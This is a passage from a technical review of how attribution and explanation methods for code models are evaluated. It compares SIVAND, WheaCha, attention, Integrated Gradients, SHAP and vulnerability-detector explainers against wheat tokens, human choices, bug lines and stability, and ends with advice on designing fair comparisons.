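All three are well above chance, but the transformer's result is weaker evidence than it appears. In variable misuse, SIVAND had to keep every variable, whether or not the model needed it. The published averages imply that variables made up roughly four-fifths of the tokens in the transformer's reduced programs. A random choice that always included the variables would match about 82% of the tokens SIVAND kept, close to attention's 86%. Nothing forced the transformer's attention onto the variables, so the overlap does show that it falls mostly on them. This is unsurprising in a model whose task is to point to variables, and it gives little evidence about which other tokens the prediction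 needed.

In method naming, the compulsory tokens are the brackets and keywords that keep a program parseable. Paths run between the leaves of the syntax tree, which are mostly names and values, so attention may miss some of the compulsory tokens. This would lower the overlap. Comparing only the tokens that SIVAND could delete would avoid both problems.

### How often attribution methods find the wheat

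Wang and colleagues ranked the parts of each program with three attribution methods (attention, Integrated Gradients and SHAP) and checked how often the highest-ranked parts contained all of the wheat. Integrated Gradients gradually changes the model's internal representation of each token from a baseline, here all zeros, to its real value, and adds up how strongly the score responds along the way. SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs.

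The table gives the range across code2vec, seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT. The last column shows how often a random choice of tokens would contain all of the wheat, assuming the wheat has eight tokens. Eight was the median for the code2vec programs that Wang and colleagues checked exhaustively.

| Share of the ranking | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Attention | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 2–8% | 4–6% | 38–53% | almost 0% |
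| top 30% | 5–11% | 5–12% | 42–60% | 0.01% |
| top 50% | 9–14% | 6–16% | 51–63% | 0.4% |
| top 70% | 16–22% | 15–38% | 57–65% | 6% |
| top 90% | 23–30% | 55–74% | 60–69% | 43% |

A random 90% of the tokens would include all eight wheat tokens about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), though the exact figure for a 40-token program is 39%. The top 90% of the Integrated Gradients ranking included all eight less often than this for every model, although the method beat chance at the top of the ranking. In at least 70% of programs, it ranked at least one wheat token in the bottom tenth.

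Several things could explain this. The test is all-or-nothing, so a method that ranks seven wheat tokens first and the eighth last fails completely. Integrated Gradients gives negative values to tokens that count against the prediction. If Wang and colleagues ranked the signed values, a wheat token that lowers the score in the full program would end up at the bottom. The all-zero baseline could also contribute, because it is unlike anything the models were trained on.

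A version of the `addItem` example suggests a further cause. Its wheat is `mItems.add()`, and Wang and colleagues point out that this contains none of the five tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Yet the fourth of those tokens is `mItems`. It must be one of the variable's other two occurrences in the method, so the explanation has the right name in a position that counts as wrong under the test. This is hardly a serious mistake for a model that relies mainly on names.

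Attention's lead also needs an explanation. The top 10% of tokens can contain eight wheat tokens only if the program has at least 80 tokens. Half of the code2vec methods that Wang and colleagues had checked exhaustively had five statements or fewer, so most probably had fewer than 80 tokens. Yet attention's top 10% contained all the wheat in 52.5% of code2vec's programs. Wang and colleagues may have ranked paths rather than tokens. If so, the top 10% of paths could include far more than 10% of the tokens, and the random column would not be a fair comparison.

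It is also unclear which programs they used for GGNN and CodeBERT. They write that they used only the 79,208 results they had checked exhaustively, but none of those came from either model.

Wang and colleagues expected the other methods to do badly because none of them looks for code that is both sufficient and necessary. The test therefore measures agreement with WheaCha's definition, not accuracy in general. Their criticism that removing the tokens SIVAND finds almost never changes a prediction also relies on that definition.

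### Agreement with people

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 164 Python tasks in *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?*, a version of the comparison of 12 attention measures mentioned earlier. Two experienced programmers marked the words in each task description that they considered important for writing the code, on average about 13 of 93 words. For five code-generating models, Kou and colleagues then counted how many of the marked words were among the 10 or 20 that each method ranked highest.

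| Method | Top 10 words | Top 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, which deletes words | 25.6–26.8% | 36.3–44.1% |
| Replacing words using BERT | 18.7–24.4% | 36.3–41.5% |
| Four gradient-based measures | 5.7–13.3% | 18.9–35.5% |
| Six measures of self-attention | 2.5–15.2% | 14.8–33.8% |
| Random choice | about 11% | about 22% |

The last row is 10 or 20 divided by 93. The true figures would be slightly higher, because most descriptions are shorter than the average. SHAP found more than twice as many of the marked words as a random choice would, while many of the gradient and attention measures did no better than chance in the top 10.

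Kou and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Both figures count tokens that both sides left out as agreement, along with those that both chose. In the ten-token example, the wheat matches the programmer's choices on seven tokens, and we would expect 6.2 matches by chance, so kappa is (7 − 6.2) / (10 − 6.2), or 0.21. Kappa never exceeded 0.18 for SHAP, while the two programmers reached 0.68 on the first 20 tasks that they marked independently. Even the best method therefore agreed with the programmers much less than they agreed with each other.

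When Kou and colleagues showed highlights to 22 computer science students, the students also preferred SHAP. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 5.13 for matching their own attention, compared with 4.59 for a gradient-based measure and 3.62 for self-attention. Even so, 14 of them did not trust the model.

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) used eye tracking to record where programmers looked while summarizing code, compared this with the SHAP values for models' summaries, and found no statistically significant relationship. This is compatible with the result of Kou and colleagues, who found only weak agreement, and for ordinary text. Gaze also differs from a deliberate choice of words, since a programmer may look for a long time at a confusing expression and take in the decisive method name at a glance.

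Neither study can show which explanation is faithful to the model. If a model's prediction depends only on `read` and programmers mark `buf`, an explanation that highlights `buf` will match their choice but be wrong about the model. A tool could even copy people's choices without running the model. GPT-5-mini did something similar when it guessed the attributions in the irrelevant-feature test by Vitale and colleagues. A faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut should differ from people's choices, and that difference may be the most useful thing it reveals.

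### Agreement with the known vulnerability

Researchers who study vulnerability detectors can compare explanations with the lines that contain the bug. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten explainers, five for detectors that represent code as a graph and five for those that represent it as a sequence of tokens. They distinguished the lines that trigger a vulnerability from the lines that a repair changes. In one example, a program reserves space for 50 characters and later copies 99 characters out of it. The line that copies the characters triggers the vulnerability by reading past the end of the space, but the repair changes a line several lines earlier to reserve more space.

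The table shows the results for SySeVR, a sequence-based detector, on synthetic programs. Each explainer selected seven tokens.

| Explainer | Score lost on removal | Share of repair-line tokens covered |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 21% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69 | 18% |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 19% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 24% |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 25% |
| Random choice | 0.13 | 15% |
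| Highest possible | not reported | 86% |

LIME was the best explainer by the first measure, while DeepLift was the worst by that measure and the best by the second. The first measure favors LIME because it scores explanations using the detector's output on altered inputs, which LIME also uses to estimate which tokens matter.

Cheng and colleagues found that the score kept was even less informative. Detectors that read graphs kept most of their score when given only a random part of the program, and on real code, deleting a random part hardly lowered the score. A high value may therefore mean only that the detector gives almost any code a similar score.

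Coverage of the vulnerable lines depends on the detector as well as the explainer. In the tests that repaired or deleted bugs, many correct warnings did not depend on the vulnerability. An accurate explanation of such a warning should highlight something else, which this measure would count as a failure. Coverage measures whether the highlights lead a developer to the bug, but it is not enough on its own to decide which explainer best describes the detector.

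In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023) tried to locate bugs by making programs crash. They aimed a directed fuzzer, which generates many inputs and steers the program toward chosen lines, at the lines each explainer highlighted. They measured how many crashes the fuzzer found per path through the program, how many of the highlighted lines ran before a crash, and how close those lines were to the crash.

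One of their examples is a real vulnerability in Libxml2, a library for reading XML files. A loop counts the characters of a very long string until the counter overflows and becomes negative. The program then reserves too little memory and crashes when it copies the string. SmoothGrad, a gradient-based explainer, highlighted the line that increases the counter and the line that returns it. Deleting both lines stopped the detector from flagging the code. GNNExplainer highlighted the line that reserves the memory, just before the crash, but deleting that line did not change the prediction.

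Ganz and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer gave the better explanation because the line it picked was closer to the crash. However, the deletion test suggests that SmoothGrad better identified what the detector relied on. SmoothGrad also found the line where the overflow begins, but that line scores worse on a measure based on distance from the crash. By the fuzzing measures, explainers designed for graphs did better overall than general-purpose ones, contrary to earlier studies that measured the loss of score.

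The ranking changes with the measure in other studies too. Cheng and colleagues found that GradCAM, which combines gradients with a network's internal values, covered more of the lines that trigger a vulnerability than the other graph explainers. Chu and colleagues compared explanations with the lines that a repair changed. GradCAM was among the weaker explainers in their study, while GNNExplainer did relatively well. The two studies used different detectors and data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the measure.

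### Stability

The simplest test of stability is to explain the same prediction twice. GNNExplainer starts its search from random numbers, so its results vary between runs on the same prediction. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared three runs on the same graph networks, using general graph data rather than code, and found a Jaccard similarity of around 0.5. At that level, two explanations of ten edges each share between six and seven edges. If two runs of the same method are only this similar, a similarity of 0.5 between two different methods isn't evidence of a real difference between them.

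Harmless rewrites are a harder test, and the results are more difficult to interpret. Renaming `buf` to `tmp` throughout the ten-token program does not change what the program does, but it removes one of the cues that the either-cue model uses. The model still predicts the label because of `read`, so the wheat shrinks from `read` and `buf` to `read` alone. The stability is only ½, although both explanations are correct. A low value counts against a method only if the model still depends on the same things after the rewrite.

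The prediction may also change, in which case the explanation should change too. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested models on predicting the output of short programs. CodeGemma's success rate fell from 30.9% to 8.9% after loop unrolling, which writes out the repetitions of a loop one by one. A stability test should therefore use only programs for which the prediction stays the same, and its results should include the number of programs excluded.

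*Coca* (2024) warns that small changes to the input, or even random noise, can easily alter explanations from LIME and SHAP. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested six explainers on four graph-based detectors. The explainers did poorly on effectiveness, on stability when the detector changed slightly, and on consistency across similar vulnerabilities. Perturbation-based methods were the most stable under slight changes to the detector's parameters, which Hu and colleagues attribute to these methods not using the detector's internals. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a tool that always highlighted the first line of a function would be perfectly stable.

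### What to fix in advance

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods calculate the same quantity, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. It cites a comparison by Krishna and others in which feature rankings from methods that people treat as interchangeable typically had correlations below 0.5. If one method follows gradients and another deletes tokens, we should expect them to disagree even when both work correctly.

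A method also tends to do well on the measure that it optimizes. CFExplainer, for example, optimizes for reversing predictions, and it outperformed other methods more consistently on that than on finding the repaired lines. Researchers should therefore choose the main measure to fit their question before they see any results. If developers want to know what to edit, the measure could be the share of predictions that a small, natural edit reverses. To learn what a model relied on, the drop in its score when the identified code is removed is more relevant than agreement with people.

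The researchers should also settle these points in advance:

1. **The prediction and its score.** Every method should explain the same output of the same model. If the researchers retrain the model, every method has to explain the retrained version.
2. **The unit and size.** A method that selects seven tokens should not compete with one that selects seven whole statements.
3. **The treatment of removed code.** Deletion favors methods that delete, and natural replacements favor methods that replace. Reporting results for both would show whether the ranking depends on this choice.
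4. **The test programs.** The sample should include programs for which a method finds no explanation, unlike the comparison of Cito and colleagues' tool with SEDC.
5. **The random baseline.** Random explanations should have the same size and obey the same restrictions, such as keeping every variable.
6. **The budget.** Every method should have the same limit on queries, and methods that involve chance should run several times.

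The query budget alone can determine which method performs best. With a limit of 100 queries per program, one-at-a-time deletion can score every token of a 40-token method in 41 queries. Delta debugging could need up to 1,720 queries in the worst case, so it might have to stop early and return a larger program than necessary. An exhaustive search for wheat could not test all 780 pairs of tokens within the limit.
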